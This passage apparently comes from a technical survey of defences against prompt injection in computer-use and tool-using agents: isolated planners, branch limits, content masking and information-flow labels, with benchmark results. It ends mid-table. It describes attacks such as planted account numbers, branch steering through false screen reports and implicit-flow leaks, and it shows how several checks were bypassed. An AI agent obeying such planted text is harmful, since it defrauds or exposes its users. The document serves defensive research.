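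The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. The receiving planner can read what arrives in the message channel, but it can only pass on what arrives in the variables channel, not read it. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output, and value tags travel with the variables. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark's attacks are too weak to show how much CaMeL adds for the newest models. The Slack example is more informative because it shows that an operating-system assistant could lose its protection each time it passes a job to an agent inside another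 app.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

CaMeL's programs call functions such as `send_money`, but a computer-use agent acts mostly through clicks and keystrokes, and it normally looks at the screen before each one. A planner that cannot see the screen doesn't know whether the browser is open, whether the bank has logged the user out, or where the payment button is.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, have the planner prepare for all of these possibilities in advance. It writes one program with a branch for every state of the screen it can foresee. Their method, which they call NOVA, organises each part of the program into three steps:

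- Observe: a quarantined vision model looks at the screen and describes it.
- Verify: a separate quarantined call compares the description with a prediction in the program, such as "this is the bank's login page", and returns true or false.
- Act: the interpreter takes the branch for that answer and clicks or types. The vision model supplies the coordinates of the button.

When the assistant goes to pay the electricity bill, the interpreter follows the login branch if the login page appears, or the form-filling branch if the payment form appears. The vision model's descriptions never reach the planner, so a paragraph planted on the page cannot add a step to the plan. Many branches deal with routine matters, such as a browser that is already open or a click that had no effect. Foerster and colleagues put general advice on these into the planner's standing instructions so that the planner can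 focus on the task.

The resulting programs are much longer than CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo, as these averages show.

| | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, without NOVA | Screen tasks, with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of a NOVA program is fallbacks that a given run never uses, but they are worth having. With up to three attempts at each of 60 tasks, the agent completed 35 with NOVA and 11 without it.

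Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the mail program Thunderbird. They report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small open model's by up to 19%, but both figures depend on repeated attempts. The 57% comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation. With isolation, it completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.4% of all OSWorld tasks alone and 29.0% within three attempts when a stronger model did the planning, a relative gain of 19%. Counting only first attempts, the figure with planning would be about 22%, slightly worse than without isolation.

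Scoring an assistant on the best of several attempts is common in this field, but it assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt and that failed attempts do no harm. An assistant that is unsure whether a payment went through cannot safely try again, because it may pay the bill twice.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, independently reran Foerster and colleagues' design with newer models and their own set-up, and got lower figures. With GPT-5.6-Luna as planner, the isolated agent completed 3 of 36 OSWorld tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 21. On 65 tasks with planted attacks, the isolated agent completed 27.7% and the unprotected agent 98.5%. The isolated agent failed every multi-step job in Thunderbird. Thirty-six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the design's results depend on how its standing instructions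 are worded, but the rerun suggests that 57% is close to the best case. No attack succeeded against the isolated agent in any of these tests.

### Harmful branches in an approved plan

The isolated planner provides control-flow integrity, the guarantee that untrusted content cannot add to or reorder the steps the planner wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues define it as confining the agent to a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Data-flow security is a separate property, which requires that untrusted content also cannot manipulate the values the program uses as tool arguments or to choose between branches. The false account number in the electricity bill violates data-flow security because an attacker chose the recipient, but it leaves control flow intact because the program has one payment step and the interpreter runs it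 once.

CaMeL handles this with value tags and policies. Like Progent's rules, these are much harder to use when an assistant acts through the screen, because a click gives a policy only a position to check.

Programs with many branches also give the attacker more opportunities. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. Misleading content on the screen causes the vision model to report something false, and the interpreter takes a branch that is harmful in the actual situation. The attacker adds no step, since the planner wrote the branch for a case where it would be right. A program for paying bills might contain a branch for suppliers the user has never paid, which copies the account number from the bill. If the bill shows the attacker's account number and the vision model wrongly reports that the electricity company is not among the saved payees, the interpreter takes this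 branch and pays the attacker.

The attack gets harder as the attacker has to cause more false reports and match more details of a particular program. Routines that appear in almost every program are the easiest targets, while triggering a transfer of funds would usually take several false reports in the right order.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences that cross-check the vision model. One compares its report with the web page's underlying code, and the other has an independent vision model confirm the result. Their attacks got past both. The second defence also raised total token use from 1.88 times that of an unprotected agent to 6.57 times. Checks for a narrow kind of deception missed other kinds, and broadening them interrupted too many legitimate tasks. Screening in general has these weaknesses, and both defences share them because they also rely on a model to recognise an attack.

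### COBRA's limits on each branch

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) accept that an attacker may influence which branch the interpreter takes, and instead use COBRA to limit what each branch can do. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the planner writes the program and a trusted model call attaches limits to each branch: the websites it may contact, the operations it may perform there, and the permitted values of important fields. Nested branches inherit the limits of the branches around them, and a branch's permissions expire when the interpreter leaves it.

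COBRA uses a proxy between the agent and the internet to check the web request that a click produces, rather than the click itself. A click on "confirm" looks the same whoever receives the money, but the request to the bank contains the account number. If the payment branch allows transfers only to the electricity company's saved account, the proxy blocks transfers to any other account, even if the screen misled the agent. The same limits apply when the agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol, so an attacker cannot avoid them by switching from the website to a connector.

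Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks, STEER-Bench, to measure this. On the 74 attack cases that every system could run, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary computer-use agent and 87.8% against Foerster and colleagues' isolated design, so control-flow integrity alone gave almost no protection against these attacks. None of the 199 attack cases for COBRA succeeded. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the component that each group of cases targeted, 174 of the 199 succeeded, which shows that those components had stopped most of these attacks. On harmless runs, COBRA kept 97% of the isolated design's performance and blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs. However, Zingrillo and colleagues also designed COBRA, and they chose the benchmark's attacks to exercise its components.

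The proxy's protection depends on a description of each website's operations, which Zingrillo and colleagues call a sitemap. Without one, the proxy can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. They tested the proxy with and without sitemaps on attacks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections on websites. Without sitemaps, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded by misusing a site that the task was allowed to use, but none succeeded once sitemaps were added. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of a comment the agent was allowed to post, and the proxy cannot judge meaning. Few sites publish such descriptions. A crawler can draft them, but in their test the drafts covered every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 web tasks.

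A model also has to translate the user's request into limits. It did so correctly in 28 of the 30 cases checked. In the other two, one set of limits blocked something the user had authorised, and the other allowed something the user had not authorised.

Paying the electricity bill safely also depends on where the permitted account number comes from. If neither the user nor a trusted source has supplied a value that matters for security, COBRA is meant to ask for it before fixing the plan. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks with a missing value, such as a delivery address. When a simulated user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 in harmless conditions. When the user told it to use the record on file, it completed none and stopped safely each time, because it had no way to confirm the record. A person paying a new supplier would therefore have to type in the account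 number, preferably from a source other than the email.

On 361 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each, COBRA completed 36.8% with GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS as vision model, compared with 23.5% for UI-TARS alone. This comparison gives COBRA an advantage because GPT-5 is by far the stronger model. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8%, while the same model without protection completed 51.0%.

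COBRA's proxies monitor only web requests and connector calls. A mail program that sends messages directly to a mail server bypasses them, as does a word processor that overwrites a file on disk. This is a serious gap for an operating-system assistant, which does much of its work outside the browser. File permissions could close part of this gap, but they cannot distinguish a reply the user wanted from one an attacker dictated.

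### Showing the planner the trusted parts of the screen

Much of what appears on a screen comes from the app or website itself, and a planner could safely see that. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace only the untrusted regions of a web page, such as reviews and messages, with labelled placeholders. The planner still sees the menus and buttons, so it can choose its steps one at a time, as an ordinary agent does. To learn about a hidden region, it asks a quarantined model, which may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or an option from a list.

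With masking, agents completed about as many tasks on ten purpose-built websites as they did without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Some tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab needed free text, which the planner could see only after the user approved it. Restricting the form of the answer blocks instructions but not false values. For example, an attacker's account number would pass as easily as the correct one because both have the same form.

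The method also needs reliable labels. Ideally the site's owner supplies them, and Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 rules covered each of three large sites. They also had a model infer the labels from a page's structure with the text removed. The model missed almost none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, but about a tenth on GitLab. Seip and colleagues tested the approach on 115 captured web pages and found that it left 37% to 44% of untrusted free text visible, depending on the model. They counted individual items and used a broader definition of untrusted content, which probably explains part of the difference. Both the GitLab rate and this one are too high for a security guarantee, because one visible paragraph can be enough for an attack.

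Seip and colleagues' own system, SA-CUA, first covers all app and page content, then uncovers only what its rules identify as trusted, so a mistake usually hides useful content instead of exposing dangerous content. The rules rely on the accessibility tree, the description of the screen that an operating system provides for screen readers, so they also work in desktop apps. In tests on 160 captured screens, SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible, but it also hid between 62% and 77% of the trusted items, depending on the model.

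SA-CUA also checks values. When the planner needs a value from a covered region, a part of the system that has not read it first works out what it should be, using only trusted sources such as the user's request or contact book. Ordinary code then compares the two, and the planner gets the value only if they match. This automates endorsement, which in other systems means asking the user whether data may be trusted. An attacker can make the check fail but cannot get a different value accepted. For the electricity bill, the check could compare the account number in the email with the one in the user's saved payees.

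Seip and colleagues tested this on 78 tasks in which the attacker substitutes a plausible false value for the right one. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, 43.6% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent in at least one of three runs, and none succeeded against SA-CUA. The two completed a similar share of the tasks, 53.4% and 50.9%. The gap was wider on ordinary OSWorld tasks, where SA-CUA completed 30.6% and the unprotected agent 58.3%. SA-CUA cannot do some tasks because no independent source can confirm the information. If a user asks for a laptop with a certain feature, the seller's page is often the only source on whether a given laptop has it. A first bill from a new supplier poses the same problem. SA-CUA also does nothing to keep data confidential, so it might still post something private on a public page.

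Google has adopted part of this idea in Chrome's agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. The agent's planner still reads web pages, and Parker describes it as "inherently vulnerable" to injection because it does. A second, isolated model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task and requires confirmation before it opens a banking site. This design keeps the flexibility that is lost when the planner can't read untrusted content, but it gives up control-flow integrity, since a page can influence every step the planner proposes. The critic should easily veto an attempt to forward the user's mail during a bill payment. A payment to the wrong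 account would be much harder to catch, because the user did ask for a payment and the critic may lack the information to tell which account is right.

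## The view that data should carry labels that decide where it may go

To judge a proposed payment, Chrome's critic would need information about where the account number came from. Information-flow control records this by giving every piece of data a label that shows how far the assistant may trust it and who may read it. When the assistant combines or rewrites data, the result inherits its label from the originals. Ordinary code checks the labels before each consequential action.

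Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives designers a rule of thumb that an attacker with a prompt injection can do anything the agent could do for its user. Most permissions stay the same whatever the assistant has read, so all of those actions remain available to the attacker. Labels can restrict them as the task goes on. For example, an assistant that has read only the user's request can make payments, but it loses that ability once a stranger's email enters the conversation.

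### Two kinds of label and how they combine

Confidentiality and integrity labels are both older than language models. *SPA* (2026), which applies them to assistants that keep working across many requests, traces confidentiality labels to the security model of Bell and LaPadula and integrity labels to that of Biba.

In its simplest form, an integrity label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Their order is written T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may flow into an untrusted place but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted one. The join, written ⊔, gives the label for a combination of two pieces of data. It is the lowest label that is at or above both of theirs, so T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. If the assistant merges the user's own notes with a stranger's email, the result is untrusted. A set of labels with such an order and a join for every pair is called a lattice. (Strictly,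 a lattice has a second operation too, which these systems don't need.)

A confidentiality label can also have just two values, public and secret. A more useful version lists the people who may read the data. Suppose four people share a house. A, B and C may read a spreadsheet of rent payments, and B, C and D may read a letter from the landlord. If the assistant combines the two in one summary, A must not see it because of the letter, and D must not see it because of the spreadsheet. The join is therefore the intersection of the two sets:

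```
{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}
```

Labels higher in this lattice allow fewer readers. Integrity labels can also be sets of people, listing everyone who may have written the data. Their join is the union, because anyone who could write to either source could have influenced the result. If the sets in the shared-house example listed writers instead of readers, all four people might have contributed to the summary.

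Each piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who its readers are. The email with the electricity bill would be labelled untrusted, with the user and the sender as its readers. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) infer an email's readers from its addresses, but note that people may have shared the message more widely.

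### Why one email taints the rest of the task

The conversation that the harness sends to the model also has a label, the join of the labels of everything in it. At the start, the conversation is trusted because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. Once the harness adds the email, the label becomes T ⊔ U = U.

Everything the model then produces is also untrusted. The model read the whole conversation before choosing its next tool call, and nobody can reliably tell which sentences influenced the choice, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Joins never move down the lattice, so later trusted messages do not remove the untrusted label. If the user later asks for a payment to a familiar gas supplier in the same conversation, that payment will still be labeled untrusted. Security researchers call this spread of the label "taint".

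The assumption is often too cautious, since a gardening newsletter probably has no effect on a gas payment. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages a response depended on and regenerates the response from those alone, which can justify a lower label. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, follows the cautious rule and tries to keep untrusted data out of the conversation until the planner needs it.

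### How FIDES hides and reveals data

FIDES combines variables, like those in Willison's dual-model design, with labels that determine when to use them.

1. Code around each tool labels the fields of its result separately. In an email, the time of arrival might be trusted and the subject and body untrusted.
2. FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the conversation. If adding the field would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields as usual.
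3. The planner can use a variable as an argument in a tool call without reading it. FIDES fills in the stored value, which keeps its own label.
4. If the planner needs something from the hidden text, it can put a question to a quarantined model and specify the format of the answer. The answer goes into a new variable, and its label is the join of the labels of the conversation and the variables that the quarantined model read.
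5. The planner can also inspect a variable. Its contents then enter the conversation and raise its label.
6. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. If it refuses the call, it tells the planner, which can try another way to finish the task.

Willison's controller hides every tool result from the planner, while FIDES hides only data that would restrict which actions the planner may take. The FIDES planner can therefore still reason over trusted fields, and it chooses its steps one at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance.

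The format of an answer also affects how much harm it can do. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice from a fixed list carries slightly more, and free text has no limit. Costa and colleagues add this capacity to the label, in the order yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text. A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted email, because the attacker controls only which of two answers the planner receives. The software that runs the quarantined model enforces the format by ruling out any output that doesn't fit it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

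Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for agent developers, and announced the addition in May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft's documentation lists trusted and untrusted as the integrity labels, and public, private and user identity as the confidentiality labels.

### Two policies and the electricity bill

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The trusted-action policy applies to consequential actions. It joins the integrity label of the decision to make the call with the integrity labels of all the call's arguments, and permits the call only if the result is trusted. The permitted-flow policy applies to calls that send data out, and permits them only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

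```
Trusted action:  label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = T
Permitted flow:  R ⊆ S
```

In the electricity bill example, the quarantined model reads the hidden email and returns the attacker's account number, as it did in CaMeL. The planner then calls the payment function with the amount and the account number as variables. The planner has read nothing untrusted, so its decision to pay is trusted, but both arguments came from the email. The join of the three labels is T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U, so FIDES refuses the payment.

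It would also refuse a genuine bill. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser rule for messages, under which the recipient and the decision to send must be trusted but the text need not be. CaMeL's value tags also allow a similar rule for payments, which would require an account number that is trusted or that the user has endorsed, but would not require a trusted amount.

Suppose instead that the planner inspects the email and follows an instruction to forward last month's messages. The trusted-action policy stops this because the decision to forward came from an untrusted conversation. The permitted-flow policy would also stop it on its own, because the attacker neither sent nor received those messages. That policy could not protect the payment, because the payment would reveal only an amount and an account number that the attacker already knows.

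Requiring every call to pass both policies would also block some actions the user wants. An email sending the bill to an accountant would fail the permitted-flow check, because the accountant was not on the original email. For sending mail, Costa and colleagues therefore tested a combined rule that accepts a call if it passes either check. This rule treats a trusted decision to share something with a new person as intentional. Under the same rule, any message with an untrusted link fails the permitted-flow check, since a link can carry data out.

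For payments, the tested rule was weaker than the formula because it checked only the decision to call the function, not the labels of the arguments. It would allow the fraudulent electricity payment, since the decision to pay came from the user's trusted request. The attacks in the AgentDojo tests did not expose this gap because they told the agent to make tool calls the attacker chose and did not try to corrupt a value in a call the user wanted.

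### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Hiding data works well when the planner can choose its steps without seeing the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, with one final response, completes it whatever the user's data contains. All other tasks are data dependent.

To copy the latest three emails into a chat message, the planner passes on variables without reading them. To send a summary of the emails, it also needs the quarantined model, but the order of steps is still fixed. To create a calendar event only if one of the emails proposes a meeting, the planner must learn something from them before it can decide what to do.

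FIDES can handle the calendar request by having the quarantined model check for a meeting proposal. The planner restricts the reply to yes or no and reads it. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar without reading them. Planted text could produce a false yes and an invented meeting, but could not add an instruction to forward mail. For requests with several possible outcomes, the planner can limit the reply to a list of options such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email". Planted text could cause the model to select any of these, so a list that includes forwarding is riskier than one that doesn't.

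Other requests, such as carrying out the items on a to-do list, cannot be reduced to a choice from a short list. FIDES, unlike CaMeL, lets the planner read the items, but if someone else could have written them, it treats every later action as untrusted. In AgentDojo, 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks are data dependent, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must open a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment or updating the user's details. FIDES refuses these actions, as its policy requires, and the benchmark counts the tasks as failures.

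The planner can also succeed by guessing. In one banking task, the planner must change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description but showed the amounts and dates, which it treated as trusted. The planner judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the description, which was the most relevant evidence. The conversation therefore stayed trusted, and the policy permitted the change, which was the right outcome in the benchmark.

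### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, both much weaker than current models. In their attack, the attacker knew the agent's tools and spelled out a sequence of calls. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still inspect a hidden email and obey it. With the checks on, none succeeded against either planner. The policies therefore provided the security, while the variables helped the agent remain useful.

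AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, all in the Slack setting, and the count fell to zero after Costa and colleagues manually reviewed and reclassified them. In some of the cases they removed across all planners, the benchmark had counted a call as a successful attack even though the policy had blocked it. Others were actions the policy permitted, such as a Slack message to people already entitled to the information, or attacks that changed only the assistant's wording, such as a recommendation to visit a certain place. That wording could still mislead a user, but FIDES can mark the text as untrusted when it displays it.

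The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each planner completed when nobody attacked. The averages give the four settings equal weight.

| Setting | GPT-4o, ordinary planner, no checks | GPT-4o, ordinary planner, checks | GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | o1, ordinary planner, no checks | o1, ordinary planner, checks | o1, FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
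| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

With the same checks enforced, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. Taint severely limited the ordinary planner, whose Slack score fell from 93.3% to 20.0% when the checks were turned on. The ordinary planner did better than FIDES in the travel setting, where the policy lets many tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as nothing confidential leaks. FIDES gained little there from hiding data in variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly and o1 used more reliably.

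Costa and colleagues describe the loss compared with an unprotected agent as modest. This fits their results without the checks, where FIDES with o1 completed about 6 points fewer tasks than the ordinary planner. With the checks on, the gap was 23 points for o1 and 34 for GPT-4o. Much of that gap comes from data-dependent tasks that the policy is meant to block, so a better model would close only part of it.

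### Labels inside an operating system

FIDES labels what an agent's tools return, but an operating-system assistant also gets data from screens, files and notifications, and may run its own commands. *Flowsh* (2026) brings the same two kinds of label to a command-line shell and lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds labels into a modified version of Android, the Android Open Harness Project, which still runs existing Android apps but treats agents as a separate kind of user.

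AOHP's labels mainly protect the user's private data. It handles a card number as follows.

1. When the number appears in an app, file, message or notification, AOHP stores it in a vault. The agent sees a typed placeholder, such as `<payment-card:…>` with a random identifier, which shows what kind of value it stands for but not the value.
2. App developers can mark sensitive fields. Where they have not, AOHP applies its own cautious detection rules.
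3. If the agent needs to use the number, it sends a request with the placeholder to a trusted program. That program checks the policy, asks the user where necessary, and does the work itself, for example by typing the number into a payment form. If the result is also sensitive, the agent gets another placeholder.
4. Taint tracking records where the number goes when a program copies, changes or combines it. AOHP checks this record before the data appears on a screen, goes into storage or leaves the phone.

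The policy's decision depends on the source of the data, the purpose, the destination and how sensitive the action is. Users can therefore see what will happen to the data before they approve a request, instead of deciding whether an app may "access files".

In the electricity bill example, a misled agent could not send the user's card number to the attacker, because it would never have seen the number. The false payee is harder for AOHP to detect, because the attacker's account number is not the user's secret, and AOHP's labels mainly mark data as private rather than as written by a stranger. AOHP does require the user's consent for transfer details and for the payment itself, so stopping the payment would depend on the user noticing the wrong account.

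Zhao and colleagues report large improvements in speed and task completion, but these come from better agent interfaces, not from the labels. They ran the agent OpenClaw on 30 phone tasks. Its average completion rate, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 54.44% on ordinary Android to 75.56% on AOHP. On the 11 tasks it finished completely on both systems, it took 44% less time and used about half as many tokens on AOHP. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to features such as structured screen descriptions, direct file handling, and a buffer that catches notifications before they vanish. The same features would help an agent on an otherwise unprotected phone.

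The evidence for AOHP's security is a case study of one payment app. Zhao and colleagues built the app for the study and marked its sensitive fields. AOHP passed all five of their checks, including whether account details appeared as placeholders, whether ordinary buttons worked without approval, and whether transfers required consent. This shows that the mechanism can work on an app prepared for it, but the study did not measure how often AOHP would miss a secret in an unmarked app or how well it would resist an attacker.

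### Reconstructing influence before each call

Labels are only useful if every program that handles the data passes them on. An assistant sends data through apps, websites and other companies' agents, and most of these return plain text with no label. The system in *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what may have influenced a tool call just before the call runs, rather than carrying labels through every transformation.

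Supporters of this view argue that checking tools in advance cannot replace labels. For example, an agent can install a "skill", a package of code and written instructions. Two versions of a skill could contain the same code, which always sends an email, but different instructions for composing the message. One uses a fixed template, while the other tells the model to include a password it has seen. A review of the code alone cannot distinguish them. The difference becomes visible only when the message is ready to send.

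At that point PACE freezes the call's arguments and runs two checks. The path check compares the arguments with values from earlier in the session and uses the matches to look for a route from untrusted or secret data to a risky effect. If it finds one, it looks for the least disruptive way to break it, which usually means blocking the call. The effect check compares what the call would do with permissions derived only from the user's request.

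For the electricity bill, the account number in the payment matches one from the email, so the path check would block the payment. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, however, the effect check can restore a blocked call that it classifies as authorised. The fraud would then succeed if the derived permission covered payments in general, but not if it limited payments to the electricity company's saved account. Their proof that dangerous routes stay cut applies to a stricter version without this exception.

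On AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks succeeded 0% to 8% of the time with PACE, depending on the model, and 48% to 100% without it. Task completion fell by less than three points. Across eight benchmarks and three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. An automated search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. PACE did worst on the InjecAgent benchmark, where 31% of attacks still succeeded with one model.

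Li and colleagues then tested parts of PACE separately on a smaller set of cases. On the AgentDojo portion, the path check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, and it kept completion at 64.6%. The path check, which traces influence, was secure mainly because it blocked almost everything, the same problem taint has in an ordinary planner. Most of PACE's useful protection came from the effect check, which compares actions with the user's request, much as Progent's rules do.

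The same study tested FIDES on the web benchmark WASP. Attacks succeeded in 24% to 40% of cases with FIDES and in 5% to 19% without any defence. A system that only hides text and refuses calls should not make attacks easier, so the likely cause is how Li and colleagues adapted FIDES to web pages. Even so, the result suggests that zero successful attacks on one benchmark may depend on policies written for that benchmark's tools.

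### The permissions of everyone who influenced an action

"Untrusted" is a crude label for people. A colleague may be the right person to update a customer's record and the wrong one to approve a payment. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, replace the two-level label with a list of everyone whose input influenced an action. The agent may act only if each of them has permission to perform that action. If *X* is the set of people who influenced it, the permitted actions are

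```
Permitted(X) = { a : every person in X may perform a }
```

In the main Conflux example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status from a report that Ben wrote. Ava and Ben both influence the update, because she requests it and his report supplies the value. The agent may proceed if both have the right to update that record. If Ben lacks that right, he cannot use Ava's through the agent, which prevents the confusion of authority that Hardy described. Conflux takes the permissions from the organisation's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write separate label policies.

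Each additional person whose data an agent reads can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so the order of reading matters. Suppose person A may perform one task with A's document, person B may perform another with B's document, and neither may perform the other's task. An agent that reads both documents first can do neither task. If it reads A's document, does A's task, and only then opens B's document in a separate branch, it can do both. A personal assistant could likewise pay the user's regular bills before it opens the day's email.

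Conflux would refuse the payment to the planted account number, because whoever wrote the email has no right to move the user's money. The real electricity company has no such right either, so its genuine bill would also be refused. The design therefore suits an office, where the people who influence a task often have overlapping permissions, better than a home computer that handles messages from strangers. Its core rule also covers kinds of action but not particular values. If Ben does have permission to pay suppliers, catching a wrong account number in his report would require additional rules on arguments.

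Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action escapes the rule if five conditions hold. Conflux must check every action, apply the rule correctly, check again at the moment of execution, and identify at least one person behind the action. It must also have an accurate record of everyone who influenced the model, which is the hardest condition to meet. If Ava copies an attacker's paragraph into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, the label omits the attacker.

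The experimental evidence for Conflux is limited. Its AgentDojo runs only read data, so they did not test whether it blocks harmful actions. A separate simulation, which used no language model, included 208 delegation cases that could be completed safely and 48 that were unsafe. The system wrongly refused 35 of the safe cases when it counted everyone who might have edited a document, but none when it had records of who had contributed. It blocked all 48 unsafe cases under both conditions, so better authorship records reduced wrongful refusals without weakening the rule.

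### Leaks through the assistant's choices

Labels follow data, but an assistant can also reveal information through what it decides to do. Suppose a stranger proposes a meeting on Friday at three, and the user has told the assistant to accept invitations when the calendar is free. An acceptance may contain no private data, but the stranger still learns from it that the user is free then, and silence suggests that the user is busy. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

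FIDES does not prevent implicit flows, in which an observer infers private data from which tool calls the agent makes. Its formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers only data that moves directly into a call. The stronger property, noninterference, requires that private data have no effect on anything an outsider can see. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive in practice, because once the assistant had looked at the calendar, it could hardly use any tool with a publicly visible effect. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, an earlier system that tracked private data on Android phones, reflect the same compromise.

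Each choice usually reveals little, but the amounts add up. A six-digit bank code has a million possible values, so 20 yes-or-no signals are enough to convey it (2^20 is 1,048,576). An attacker would have to make the assistant's visible steps depend on the code 20 times. The trusted-action policy makes that difficult, because text from the attacker cannot set the steps of a consequential task. The remaining risk comes mostly from the user's own standing instructions, such as the one about invitations, which strangers can trigger repeatedly.

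Implicit flows can also weaken integrity. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that older tracking tools follow values through a program's memory, but a language model may paraphrase hostile text or use it to choose the next tool, leaving no value to follow. FIDES handles both cases by treating everything a model produces as influenced by everything it read. PACE matches values, so it can lose track of them when a model rewords them. *Ghost in the Agent* proposes NeuroTaint, which looks for such hidden influence in the records of past runs, so it can help explain an attack but cannot stop one in progress.

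*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires separate authority for the decision to act. Suppose planted text makes the assistant pay the electricity company a second time. The account number comes from the saved payees, so a check on that value alone would pass even though the attacker caused the payment. Santos-Grueiro's system separately checks who may set each important field, what effect the call will have, and whether the call should happen at all. A trusted program can release a narrow value from an untrusted document for use in one field. An amount released from the bill could fill the amount field but could not authorise a second payment.

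In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got past these checks, and the agent finished 231 tasks safely. Another 73 failed because the system could not parse the model's output, 61 because the action lacked authorisation, and 35 because the agent acted with permission but did not solve the task. Santos-Grueiro does not claim full noninterference, and neither do Li and colleagues, who note that a refusal is itself visible. An attacker who sees the assistant stop replying may learn that its next message would have contained something private.

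## Can the right permissions be known before the task runs, and who sets them?

Permissions, rules and labels all enforce a decision that somebody has to make beforehand. This was easy in most of the tests so far because the testers knew the task. Alhindi, for example, took each agent's functions from AgentDojo's answer key. A general assistant learns its next task only when the user makes a request, which may not show what the task needs. "Pay the electricity bill" at least names an action and a payee, but if the user says "Deal with this morning's mail", the assistant has to read the mail to find out whether the task involves a payment, a calendar entry or nothing at all.

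Sceptics conclude that a grant made in advance will be either too narrow to finish such jobs or too wide to stop an attack. Supporters of least privilege reply that most requests contain enough information to set the permissions, and that the assistant can ask about the rest. Who is right depends partly on the action, because the user may lose some privacy if a grant includes an extra folder but loses money if it includes the wrong payee.

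### A graded list of actions

The table sorts an assistant's actions by how much harm a mistake can do and shows what each of the five views would require. It is an illustration, not a standard.

| Action | Train and screen the model | Confine it with the operating system | Grant functions by task | Isolate the planner | Label the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
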